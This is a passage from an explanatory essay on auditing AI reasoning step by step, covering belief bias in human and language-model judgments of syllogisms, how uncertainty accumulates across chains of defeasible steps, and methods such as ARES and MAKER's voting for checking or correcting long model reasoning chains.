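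Cross-examination also depends on someone knowing what to ask. An opponent who has read the film review can ask whether any of the activists has finished college, but an auditor who has seen only the two quotations probably wouldn't think to ask.

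## Can people and models judge a step without being swayed by its conclusion?

An auditor who has all the context a step needs can still misjudge it through *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an inference because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the inference is valid. A local check requires the auditor to ignore whether the conclusion is true, and people find this hard.

Psychologists usually measure belief bias with *syllogisms*, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Half the syllogisms in a test are valid and half are invalid, and each half includes both believable and unbelievable conclusions. Someone who judged validity alone would accept the same share of believable and unbelievable conclusions.

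### Four arguments about cigarettes

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 British students one problem of each kind. The students read a passage of about 80 words, written like a newspaper article, that contained the two premises. They had to assume that everything in it was true and answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. One set of materials was about smoking:

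| Step | Conclusion is | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid | Believable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
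| Invalid | Unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The argument that some addictive things are not cigarettes is invalid, but it is tempting because everyone can think of other addictive things. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world and cheap ones were not addictive, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

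In Evans and colleagues' second experiment, some students saw the premises without the passage, and some did not have to explain their answers. Neither change made a significant difference. In the third, the instructions stressed twice that students should say "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage.

| Step and conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
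|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The later experiments suggest that people accept about two-thirds of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, not nine-tenths. The stricter instructions did not visibly lower this rate, which was already 66% without them.

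### What a pass is worth

Invalid steps matter most to an auditor when they lead to believable conclusions. Someone will probably investigate if an AI system reports something incredible, but a believable answer gets no such attention, so the local check may be the only chance to find the bad step. The faulty textbook proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem went unnoticed this way.

Suppose an auditor checks 100 steps with believable conclusions, ten of them invalid, and accepts steps at the rates in the third experiment. The auditor passes about 82 valid steps and seven invalid ones, so 7.6% of the passed steps are invalid, compared with 10% before the check. If the conclusions were unbelievable, the auditor would pass about 48 valid steps and fewer than one invalid step, so 1.2% of the passed steps would be invalid. At the rates in the first experiment, a pass on a believable conclusion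 would be no evidence that the step was valid, because the students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often.

Belief bias also makes auditors reject sound steps. In these experiments, students rejected between 38% and 54% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Auditors might reject an AI system's correct argument for a surprising finding just as often.

Asking auditors for their reasons helps somewhat in finding biased verdicts. Across the three experiments, students who accepted a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises 68% of the time, while those who rejected it did so only 19% of the time. The difference was smaller for invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where students who accepted the argument mentioned both premises 30% of the time and those who rejected it did so 41% of the time. Evans and colleagues think some of the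 explanations were rationalizations of verdicts the students had already reached based on their beliefs.

### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold?

In all three experiments, students distinguished valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the second, the acceptance rate for valid arguments was 49 percentage points higher than for invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 20 points higher when it was believable. Many psychologists inferred that belief changes the quality of reasoning. On one account, people accept a believable conclusion without much thought but look for counterexamples to one they doubt.

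Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, used a mathematical model to separate reasoning from mere willingness to say "valid". In their model, a person recognizes a valid syllogism with probability *D* and otherwise guesses "valid" with probability *g*:

P("valid" | valid syllogism) = *D* + (1 − *D*)*g*

Belief could change *D*, *g* or both. If *D* is 0.4, for example, raising *g* from 0.3 to 0.7 raises acceptance from 58% to 82% with no change in reasoning. Klauer and colleagues' results were still consistent with belief affecting reasoning itself.

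Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) disagreed, arguing that belief bias almost entirely reflects how willing people are to say "valid", and that the usual comparison of acceptance rates had misled researchers for decades. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) explains their argument, which relies on signal detection theory.

In this theory, every argument strikes the reader as more or less strong. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reader says "valid" whenever an argument's apparent strength exceeds a threshold. If the strengths of both kinds follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between the two averages is

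*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of valid arguments that the reader accepts, *F* is the share of invalid ones, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The better a reader distinguishes valid from invalid arguments, the larger *d*′ is. Moving the threshold changes *H* and *F* but not *d*′.

Take a reader whose *d*′ is always 1:

| Threshold | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Gap |
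|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| High | 69% | 31% | 38 points |

If this reader uses the low threshold for believable conclusions and the high one for unbelievable conclusions, the gap is smaller for believable ones, even though the reader reasons equally well about both. The cigarette experiments also found a smaller gap for believable conclusions.

Researchers test whether real readers behave this way by asking how confident they are in each verdict. Each level of confidence acts as another threshold, so the answers trace a curve of *H* against *F*. Dube and colleagues found that the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on roughly the same curve, which is what a change of threshold alone would produce.

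The formula still leaves a difference in the second cigarette experiment, where *d*′ is 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. But those acceptance rates pool many people's answers, which can distort the result. Trippas and colleagues avoided this by modeling differences between people, syllogisms and studies. They combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found almost no difference. A measure similar to *d*′ was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with widely overlapping margins of error.

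### Replies to the threshold account

Critics, including Klauer, pointed out that the same curves could arise if a believable conclusion makes an argument *seem* stronger, whether or not it is valid, while the threshold stays the same. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate the two explanations by showing 40 students only believable conclusions and another 39 only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, so a general increase in apparent strength should cancel out. It did not cancel out, as the first group accepted 58% of invalid arguments and the second accepted 34%.

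Stephens and colleagues conclude that belief lowers the threshold for accepting an argument, and they kept that view in their 2019 journal article, *Belief bias is response bias*. Their inference depends on the groups adjusting their thresholds to the material. If students arrive with a fixed idea of how strong an argument has to be, a believable conclusion could make more arguments meet that standard in one group than in the other, and the results would look the same.

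The average in the meta-analysis also hides differences between people. Trippas and colleagues looked again at 182 participants who had taken a short test of trick questions, such as how long five workers need to make five widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. (The answer is 100 days, not five.) They compared people who had answered at least one question correctly with people who had answered none:

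| Participants | *d*′, believable conclusions | *d*′, unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct (111 people) | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| None correct (71 people) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The more analytic participants were better at both kinds of problem, and much better when they doubted the conclusion. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which belief affected the accuracy of higher-ability people solving complex syllogisms without a time limit. Those conditions are closer to an expert audit than those of the average experiment. The evidence that belief changes people's willingness to say "valid" is strong, but careful auditors may also reason better about some conclusions than others.

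### What training and incentives could change

If belief only lowers the threshold, a company could counteract it by penalizing auditors for passing bad steps. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that the demands of a task can move the threshold without changing how well a person tells good arguments from bad. With this penalty, the reader in the earlier example would accept 31% of invalid arguments instead of 69%, but would also reject 31% of valid ones instead of 7%. The extra rejections may be acceptable if a second auditor reviews every rejected step. The penalty may also have little effect, because Trippas and colleagues report that people tend to move their thresholds only slightly when experimenters try to shift them.

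If the threshold account is right, a course in logic would help auditors tell valid steps from invalid ones, but they would still accept believable conclusions too readily. If belief weakens the reasoning itself, auditors need practice looking for counterexamples to conclusions they already accept, and this should improve *d*′ most for believable conclusions. A company can find out which remedy works by testing auditors before and after training. The test should include valid steps as well as invalid ones, because an auditor who rejects everything would get a perfect score if only the bad steps caught were counted.

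### Belief bias in language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up both our beliefs and our habit of relying on them. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested models on syllogisms, on whether one sentence implies another, and on the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. Like people, the models, which are now several generations old, answered more accurately when a problem's content supported the correct inference.

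A 2026 task tested for this effect at SemEval, a series of shared evaluations in which research teams build systems for the same problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the main subtask, in which systems label syllogisms as valid or invalid. The dataset has 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. To score well, a system has to be accurate and show little *content effect*, the influence of believability on its answers. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues report in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) that the full task covers 12 languages and sometimes includes irrelevant premises.

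The bias persisted, at least in small models. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, had limited skill with syllogisms and a high content effect. The model was more useful for translating each syllogism into logical formulas, which a separate program, a theorem prover, then checked. Because the prover uses only the formulas, a conclusion's believability can influence the verdict only through a bad translation.

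Other teams tried to remove the bias through training. Shaikh and colleagues generated syllogisms from rules to avoid the noise in examples written by a language model. During training, they penalized their system when plausibility affected its answers. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports significantly less bias in small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation.

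These results come from small models, so they are a poor guide to how a large reasoning model would audit a step. The UFAL-CUNI team also found that the ranking formula is so sensitive, and the sample so small, that an accurate system with little bias can be penalized too heavily. For example, if a system makes only three mistakes, all three might involve believable conclusions by chance, which can look like bias.

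Anyone who wants to use a model as an auditor can run the four-way test on it, preferably with steps from the relevant field. The test is especially important if the auditor resembles the model it audits. Similar models are likely to rate the same false conclusions as believable, so the auditor would be most likely to accept faulty steps where the other model makes mistakes.

### Replacing the content with neutral terms

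The most direct countermeasure is to replace the content with letters, so that nobody has an opinion about the conclusion. The invalid argument about addictive things becomes "No A are B. Some C are B. Therefore, some A are not C."

People often misjudge logic even when the content is removed. Trippas and colleagues showed online participants two abstract syllogisms and asked them to pick the valid one. They chose correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When there were four syllogisms and only one was valid, they chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

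Replacing only some of the words with nonsense does not prevent belief bias either. In Stephens and colleagues' experiments, the term that linked the premises was a nonsense word such as "krabbers", but the conclusions were still about familiar things like beer, and the students still showed the bias.

Neutral terms help little when a step depends on subject knowledge. The two children of "no data can be lost" would become "every A has been B-ed" and "every C stays for 30 days", and the conclusion would be "no D can be E-ed". An auditor cannot judge this step because the neutral terms hide the connection between copying a table and losing data. The company could first state that connection in extra premises, such as "a record that arrives intact is not lost". An auditor could then judge the translated step, but a database specialist would have to confirm the new premises, and the specialist's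 beliefs could influence that judgment too.

### Hiding conclusions

An auditor who does not know the root claim cannot favor the verdict that supports it. For example, someone can check "speed is unchanged" without knowing that a release planned for tomorrow depends on it. But the auditor still sees the step's own conclusion, which is what the syllogism experiments varied, and whoever audits the root's own step must see the root.

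The auditor could instead see only the children and write down what follows from them. Some evidence supports working in this direction. Evans and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud and noted whether they mentioned the premises or the conclusion first. Students who went from the premises to the conclusion accepted 54% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 78% for those who went from the conclusion to the premises and 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion. But the students chose their own approach, so the better reasoners may have preferred to start with the premises. Even the students who did so accepted more than half of these invalid arguments.

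In technical work, a set of facts usually supports many conclusions, and an auditor may not think of the one the tree depends on. Trippas and colleagues also note that people find some syllogisms hard to evaluate but fairly easy when they have to produce a conclusion themselves, and suggest the two tasks involve different thinking. Hiding the conclusion may therefore replace one kind of mistake with another. It also removes context that an expert may need, for example to decide how strictly to read "no data".

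Comparing two arguments can reduce the influence of belief without hiding anything. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people saw two syllogisms side by side, judged which was valid, and showed no sign of belief bias. When they could view only one set of premises at a time, an effect of belief returned, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. An auditor could also compare two arguments for the same answer, but someone has to supply the second argument, and in a real audit both may be invalid.

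### Asking for a counterexample

Several theories hold that people look for counterexamples mainly when they doubt a conclusion. If so, asking for one every time should make auditors treat believable conclusions with the same suspicion. For the software update, the request might be:

> Describe a situation in which the migration copies every table, old tables stay for 30 days, and the company still loses data.

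Other people can check a counterexample, whatever the auditor believed. If the auditor describes a migration that creates every table but cuts off long notes, a colleague can confirm that both children are true on the loose reading and that data is still lost.

Failing to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence than finding one, and how weak depends on what the auditor knows. Someone who has never seen a migration go wrong may be unable to imagine how one could, and pass the step in good faith. Searching for counterexamples lets auditors use the subject knowledge that neutral terms remove, but it works only if they have that knowledge.

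### Auditors with no stake in the answer

Asking someone outside the project to do the checking should help a company reduce *motivated reasoning*, in which people argue for what they want to be true. But belief bias can occur without a motive. Trippas and colleagues give the example of an invalid argument that all roses are flowers, which many people accept even though they have no stake in the conclusion.

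An outsider would need to have no opinion about the conclusion, like the judges in Ought's film-review experiment. In technical fields, most people without an opinion also lack the relevant knowledge. They may be able to judge steps that depend only on wording or arithmetic, but they cannot tell whether a copied table preserves long notes.

### From syllogisms to expert audits

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and the problems covered a narrow range. In 21 of the 22 studies in the meta-analysis, all the syllogisms came from the same 16 of 512 possible forms. None of the problems required specialist knowledge. An expert auditor can draw on more counterexamples, which should help, but also has firmer beliefs about the conclusions, which may not help. The results for the more analytic participants suggest that an expert could perform well overall and still be weakest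 at checking answers they already accept.

Experts can also legitimately use their beliefs to judge a step. If an auditor knows that the children are true and the conclusion is false, the step must be invalid, even if the auditor cannot yet say why. For example, an engineer who has confirmed that the migration copied every table, but knows that customers are missing notes, should reject the step to "no data can be lost".

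The students who rejected the valid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive could not rely on this reasoning. A valid argument for a false conclusion must have a false premise, but their instructions were to take the premises as true. An auditor making a local check is in the same position unless there is separate evidence for the children. The reasoning also fails in the other direction, since an expert who is sure that no data was lost still has to check whether the two children show it.

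## Why can a chain of plausible steps end in an unreliable conclusion?

Even an auditor who judges steps well will be slightly unsure about many of them. A 1% doubt about one step hardly matters, but a large tree has hundreds of steps and leaves, and the doubts add up at the root.

### Adding up small doubts

Suppose first that every step is valid and only the leaves are uncertain. The root can then be false only if at least one leaf is false, and the probability of that is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. The philosopher Ernest Adams made this result the basis of a theory of reasoning from uncertain premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first proved it in 1966. If *U* is the *uncertainty* of a statement, meaning the probability that it is false, then for any valid argument:

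*U*(conclusion) ≤ *U*(premise 1) + … + *U*(premise *n*)

If "no data can be lost" follows from two leaves with uncertainties of 2% and 3%, its uncertainty is at most 5%, regardless of how the errors are related.

The rule also covers doubtful steps if we write each one as an extra premise of the form "if the children's answers are true, this answer is true", as in Harth's model. Suppose that all the leaves in the earlier tree with 121 steps are certain and each step has a 1% chance of failing. The uncertainties add up to 121%, so the rule guarantees nothing about the root. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 121 steps hold is 0.99¹²¹ ≈ 30%. The root may still be true when a step fails, as in the lucky migration, but the tree no longer establishes it.

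To guarantee 95% confidence in the root without assuming independence, each step could fail at most once in 2,420 times.

The sum can be too pessimistic when an argument doesn't need all its premises to be true. Suppose a company can restore its data if it has the password and at least one of two backups is good. The password has an uncertainty of 10% and each backup 20%, which gives a sum of 50%. But the chance that both backups are bad is at most 20%, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 30%. A refined version of Adams's rule gives this limit by counting each backup at half weight, because the conclusion fails only if both backups do. A premise that the argument doesn't need has a weight of zero.

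### Two strong links that support nothing

A *defeasible* step makes its conclusion likely but, unlike a valid step, can be overturned by further information. A chain of defeasible steps can give no support to its final conclusion even when each step is strong on its own.

Suppose ten of the company's customer accounts have very long notes. The migration script copies nine of them without reporting an error. In the whole database, the script copies 1,000 accounts without reporting an error, and 950 of these arrive intact. We now have two strong links:

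- If an account has very long notes, there is a 90% chance that the script reports no error.
- If the script reports no error, there is a 95% chance that the account arrives intact.

None of the accounts with long notes arrive intact, because the new database cuts long notes off, yet multiplying the two figures suggests that about 86% of them do. The nine accounts are among the 50 that the script damaged without reporting an error, and nine is too few to change the 95% much.

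Let *A* be "the account has very long notes", *B* "the script reports no error" and *C* "the account arrives intact". The second link gives the share of all *B* cases that are *C*, but the chain needs the share of cases that are both *A* and *B*. If that share is 95%, the multiplication works:

P(*C* | *A*) ≥ P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*) = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

Out of 1,000 accounts with long notes, the script would report no error for 900, and 855 of those would arrive intact. The total number that arrive intact could be higher, because some of the other 100 might too.

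Adams's rule still holds in the bad case if all the uncertainties describe the same accounts. Among the ten accounts with long notes, the first link fails once and the second fails nine times, so their uncertainties are 10% and 90%. These add up to 100%, so the rule correctly gives no guarantee about the conclusion. The mistake was using a 95% success rate from a different population.

An auditor who checks a defeasible step therefore needs a different question from the one for a valid step:

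> If the children's answers and all the claims supporting them in the tree are true, how likely is this answer?

For one of the ten accounts, the auditor would have to estimate the chance that it arrives intact, given both the clean report and the long notes. Someone who knows about the 255-character limit would put that chance at zero.

An auditor can check a valid step without looking below its children, but if the step is defeasible, meaning that further facts could overturn it, a fact several levels down may change the verdict. Someone could list the subtree's unusual facts beside each step, but they would have to know which unusual facts matter.

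### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Defeasible reasoning is common outside computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces its study to Aristotle, who noted that in everyday matters we rely on generalizations that hold only "for the most part". In 1949, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a claim can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of exceptional circumstances.

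Information that overturns a defeasible step is a *defeater*. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. If an object looks red, you have a reason to believe it is red. Learning that it is under a red light undercuts this reason without suggesting that the object is another color, since red things look red in red light too.

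In the software example, a customer's complaint about a missing note rebuts the claim that "no data can be lost". The discovery that the script reports success before it has finished writing undercuts the step from the clean report to that claim, even if every record is safe. Checking whether the records are intact would not reveal this second flaw, so an auditor who wants to judge the reasoning has to look for undercutting defeaters.

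The accounts with long notes illustrate what Pollock calls a *subproperty defeater*, a type of undercutting defeater. If most *B* cases are *C*, you have a reason to expect the next *B* case to be *C*. You lose that reason if you learn that the case is also *A* and that the share of *C* differs among cases that are both *A* and *B*.

Writing all the exceptions into each step of a tree, so that every step is valid, is impractical for most claims about software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with laws of nature that have exceptions: the list would be very long, and nobody has yet encountered, or can perhaps even imagine, all the cases that belong on it.

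### Which rules of inference survive

*Transitivity* is the rule that if *A* leads to *B* and *B* leads to *C*, then *A* leads to *C*. It holds for valid steps, but the accounts show that it fails for defeasible ones. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, studied which rules a logic of "normally" can keep:

| Rule | Given | Conclude |
|---|---|---|
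| Transitivity (rejected) | If *A*, normally *B*. If *B*, normally *C*. | If *A*, normally *C*. |
| Cut | If *A*, normally *B*. If *A* and *B*, normally *C*. | If *A*, normally *C*. |
| Cautious monotonicity | If *A*, normally *B*. If *A*, normally *C*. | If *A* and *B*, normally *C*. |
| And | If *A*, normally *B*. If *A*, normally *C*. | If *A*, normally both *B* and *C*. |

Transitivity fails even when the first link is certain. All penguins are birds, and birds normally fly, but penguins do not. Kraus and colleagues prove that adding transitivity to their basic rules would bring back *monotonicity*, the principle that new information never overturns a conclusion, so the resulting logic would have no defeasible steps.

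Cut repairs the chain by including *A* as well as *B* in the premise of the second link. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that accepting Cut means accepting that confidence does not fall along a chain of such inferences. They also point out that Cut and cautious monotonicity both fail if "normally" means that a probability exceeds some fixed threshold. If the threshold is 88%, for example, links of 90% and 95% both exceed it, but they guarantee a probability of only 85.5% for the conclusion.

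Auditors who pass every step that seems at least 88% likely cannot assume that a chain of passed steps would itself pass. Under Adams's approach, the conclusion can be as close to certain as we like, but only if the premises are close enough to certain, and longer arguments need premises that are even closer.

### The lottery and the preface

The *lottery paradox* shows how badly a fixed threshold for accepting claims can fail. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If that is enough to accept "ticket 1 will lose", it is enough to accept the same claim about every other ticket. Together, these million conclusions imply that no ticket will win, but we know that one will.

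Each conclusion has an uncertainty of one in a million. A million of these uncertainties add up to 1, so Adams's rule allows the combined conclusion to be certainly false, which it is. Adams and Levine stress that this depends on many premises. The conclusion of an argument from two or three nearly certain premises cannot be so uncertain.

Pollock resolves the lottery paradox by refusing to conclude that any particular ticket will lose. The reasons for thinking that the other 999,999 tickets will lose, together with the fact that one ticket must win, make an equally good argument that ticket 1 will win. The same is true of every ticket, so the arguments defeat each other.

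In the *preface paradox*, an author checks every sentence in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, even though the author's beliefs cannot all be true.

An auditor who has checked a large tree is in the author's position. If each of the 364 steps and leaves in the earlier tree has a 1% chance of being wrong, the auditor should expect between three and four errors, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that the tree contains no errors is about 2.6%. The auditor can reasonably pass every item and still doubt that the whole tree is correct. Unlike in the lottery, more work can help, because rechecking each item may find the errors.

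### Scoring a tree by its weakest step

An auditor with a score for every step needs a way to combine the scores. Pollock argues against multiplying them. If 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is only 0.37, so under multiplication we could hardly ever justify a conclusion that rests on 100 premises. But engineers readily use 100 measurements to calculate the size of a bridge girder. Pollock therefore proposes the *weakest link principle*, under which an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step.

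The two methods, and Adams's sum, give very different results for a long chain of steps that are each 99% reliable:

| Method | 10 steps | 121 steps | Matches the chance that every step holds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest step | 99% | 99% | All the steps fail together |
| Product | 90% | 30% | The errors are independent |
| One minus the sum | 90% | No guarantee | The errors coincide as little as possible |

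A girder calculation can tolerate small measurement errors, and engineers add a safety margin. So the conclusion that the girder is strong enough can be much more probable than the claim that all 100 measurements are exactly right. The engineer's practice therefore does not show that the chance of an error somewhere stays at 1%. A step in a proof or a migration often has no margin for error.

Pollock is also measuring something other than how often a conclusion is wrong. He compares two lotteries in which ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. In the first, each of the nine other tickets has an 11% chance. In the second, each of the 9,999 other tickets has an 11-in-a-million chance. The chance of being wrong in concluding that ticket 1 will lose is the same in both, but Pollock thinks we have less justification for that conclusion in the second lottery, because ticket 1's chance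 of winning is not much lower than any other ticket's.

For someone deciding whether to delete the old tables, the chance of error matters more. The probability that all the steps hold can't exceed the reliability of the weakest step, and that step is where one repair would help most. But the weakest-step score doesn't change when other steps improve. If one step is 90% reliable and the other 120 are 99% reliable, the weakest-step score is 90% and the product of all the reliabilities is 27%. Making those 120 steps 99.9% reliable raises the product to 80%, while the weakest-step score stays at 90%.

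### Dropping premises that failed an earlier check

Any way of combining scores depends on what each score takes as given. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, propose a method called ARES that checks each step of an AI model's reasoning using only the given facts and the conclusions that survived earlier checks. It needs an *entailment model*, here a language model that estimates how likely it is that a set of premises supports a conclusion. The method works as follows:

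1. Start with the given facts as the set of premises.
2. Have the entailment model estimate the probability that the next claim follows from the current premises, and record it.
3. Add the claim to the premises with that probability, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Continue to the end of the chain.
5. Repeat the whole process many times. A claim's score is the average of its recorded probabilities.

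Suppose the first claim follows from the facts with probability 0.9. The second follows with probability 0.95 if the first is among the premises, and with probability 0 otherwise. The second claim receives 0.95 in 90% of the runs and 0 in the rest, so its score is close to 0.855. This is the repaired calculation from the accounts example, because the entailment model is given both the original facts and the intermediate claim.

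You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For a chain of *m* claims, the estimated scores are all within *ε* of their exact values, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if the number of runs *N* satisfies

*N* ≥ ln(2*m*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

With *ε* and *δ* both at 0.1, a chain of ten claims needs 265 runs and a chain of 121 needs 390, so the number of runs grows much more slowly than the length of the chain.

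To test ARES on long chains, You and colleagues generated puzzles called ClaimTrees, in which each step applies a rule to an abstract symbol. They removed one rule, so the step that used it and everything derived from that step had no basis. In one example, a chain applied a rule that did not exist, then a genuine rule to the result. A method that assumed all earlier claims were true scored the second step at 1.00, while ARES scored it at 0.00.

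The first method had made no mistake about the inference, which was valid. It had made a local check, while the answer key also counted accumulation errors. This explains much of the gap in the first column below, which shows F1 scores averaged over sound and unsound claims, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Method | ClaimTrees | PRMBench | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 90.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% |
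| Each claim judged with all earlier claims as given | 49.1% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| One judge reads the whole chain | 62.8% | 64.3% | 38.1% |

PRMBench and DeltaBench contain more natural reasoning, including long mathematical derivations. On PRMBench, the judge that read the whole chain did as well as ARES, although the paper's text describes ARES as the best method there. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the judge scored 67.5% and ARES 63.6%. You et al. note that in natural data, errors spread less and annotators do not always mark the later claims that an error affects, so ARES has less opportunity to help.

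In another test on PRMBench, each method had to pick the correct solution from two versions, one of which contained an error. When the methods used only the score of the last step, ARES was right 66% of the time and the local check 24%. When they averaged the scores of all the steps, the local check was right 79% of the time and ARES 73%. A local check can therefore be good at detecting that a solution contains a bad step, even though its score for the last step is weak evidence about the steps before it.

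The theorem limits only the error from using a finite number of runs. It holds for any entailment model, even one that accepts every inference and so gives every claim a score of 1 no matter how many runs are used. If a model has belief bias, ARES will estimate its biased judgments very precisely. You et al. acknowledge that ARES can only improve on a model that already judges entailment correctly. They found that Qwen3-4B often accepted the next claim too readily, and with that model ARES scored only 49.8% on DeltaBench.

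ARES also takes the probabilities of the given facts as inputs, so it does not check the leaves. If two errors cancel out, as in the earlier budget example, it can correctly report that an answer has no support even though the answer is true.

### A million steps without an error

ARES estimates how far errors have spread but does not correct them. A chain can be extremely long if each error can be corrected before the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models went wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

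The system, MAKER, used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. The model received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting positions. MAKER repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It then passed the winning positions to the next call and solved the whole puzzle without error.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, all wrong votes agree with each other, and the votes are independent. If an answer wins once it is *k* votes ahead, the right answer wins with probability

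1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

For the tree with 121 steps that are each 99% reliable, requiring a lead of two votes at each step would raise the probability that every step is right from 30% to 98.8%. This would take about two votes per step on average. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At the same 99% reliability, a lead of four would give a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

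Several features of the puzzle make this possible:

- **Each step has a known right answer.** The prompt supplies the strategy, so the model only has to carry it out. The researchers could also measure the error rate on a sample of moves before starting.
- **The right answer is the most common one.** The model made few errors on single moves, so further votes favored the correct move.
- **Answers are easy to compare.** Two votes agree only if they give exactly the same move and positions, so nobody has to judge whether they mean the same thing.
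- **The current position is all that matters.** The history of the game cannot make a move unreliable in the way that long notes made a clean report unreliable.
- **Repeated attempts rarely fail together.** In two runs on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times.

In the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, especially when the model gave very long or badly formatted answers. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding such answers and trying again, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

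Agreement is weak evidence when errors are shared. Pollock argues that how much to trust two witnesses who agree depends on how often such people are right *when they agree*. In a community where people back each other up only when they are lying, a second witness would make a story less credible. Agreement among copies of one AI model can mislead even without lying, because the copies may all overlook the same thing.

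Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If each vote had a one-in-three chance of being right, like the students' verdicts on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, voting until one verdict led by three would produce the right verdict only 11% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make shared errors less likely. They distinguish *execution*, which they tested, from *insight*, such as working out a strategy or how to divide up a task. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, a more general version of the system also used voting to choose how to split each problem. A multiplication has an exact answer that anyone can check, but if every proposed breakdown of the claim "this software update is safe to release" leaves out security, the winning one will too.

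## Are evaluators more accurate on single steps than on whole solutions?

Rechecking each move worked in the Towers of Hanoi because the model was nearly always right about a single move. An auditor who relies on local checks needs similar accuracy on single steps of harder reasoning. Much of the evidence comes from AI models that check mathematics, where experts can usually tell whether a check was correct.

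The results are mixed. Reviewing a solution step by step often catches more flaws, but it can lead evaluators to reject sound solutions more often. The scores are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what a correct step is.

### What counts as a correct step

Researchers first graded single steps to train models. Rewarding models only for correct answers may also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach them. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) gave models feedback on intermediate steps instead. According to *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), this can stabilize training and improve the final results.

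A model trained to score steps is called a *process reward model*. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) points out that these models measure whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, which even an incorrect step can do.

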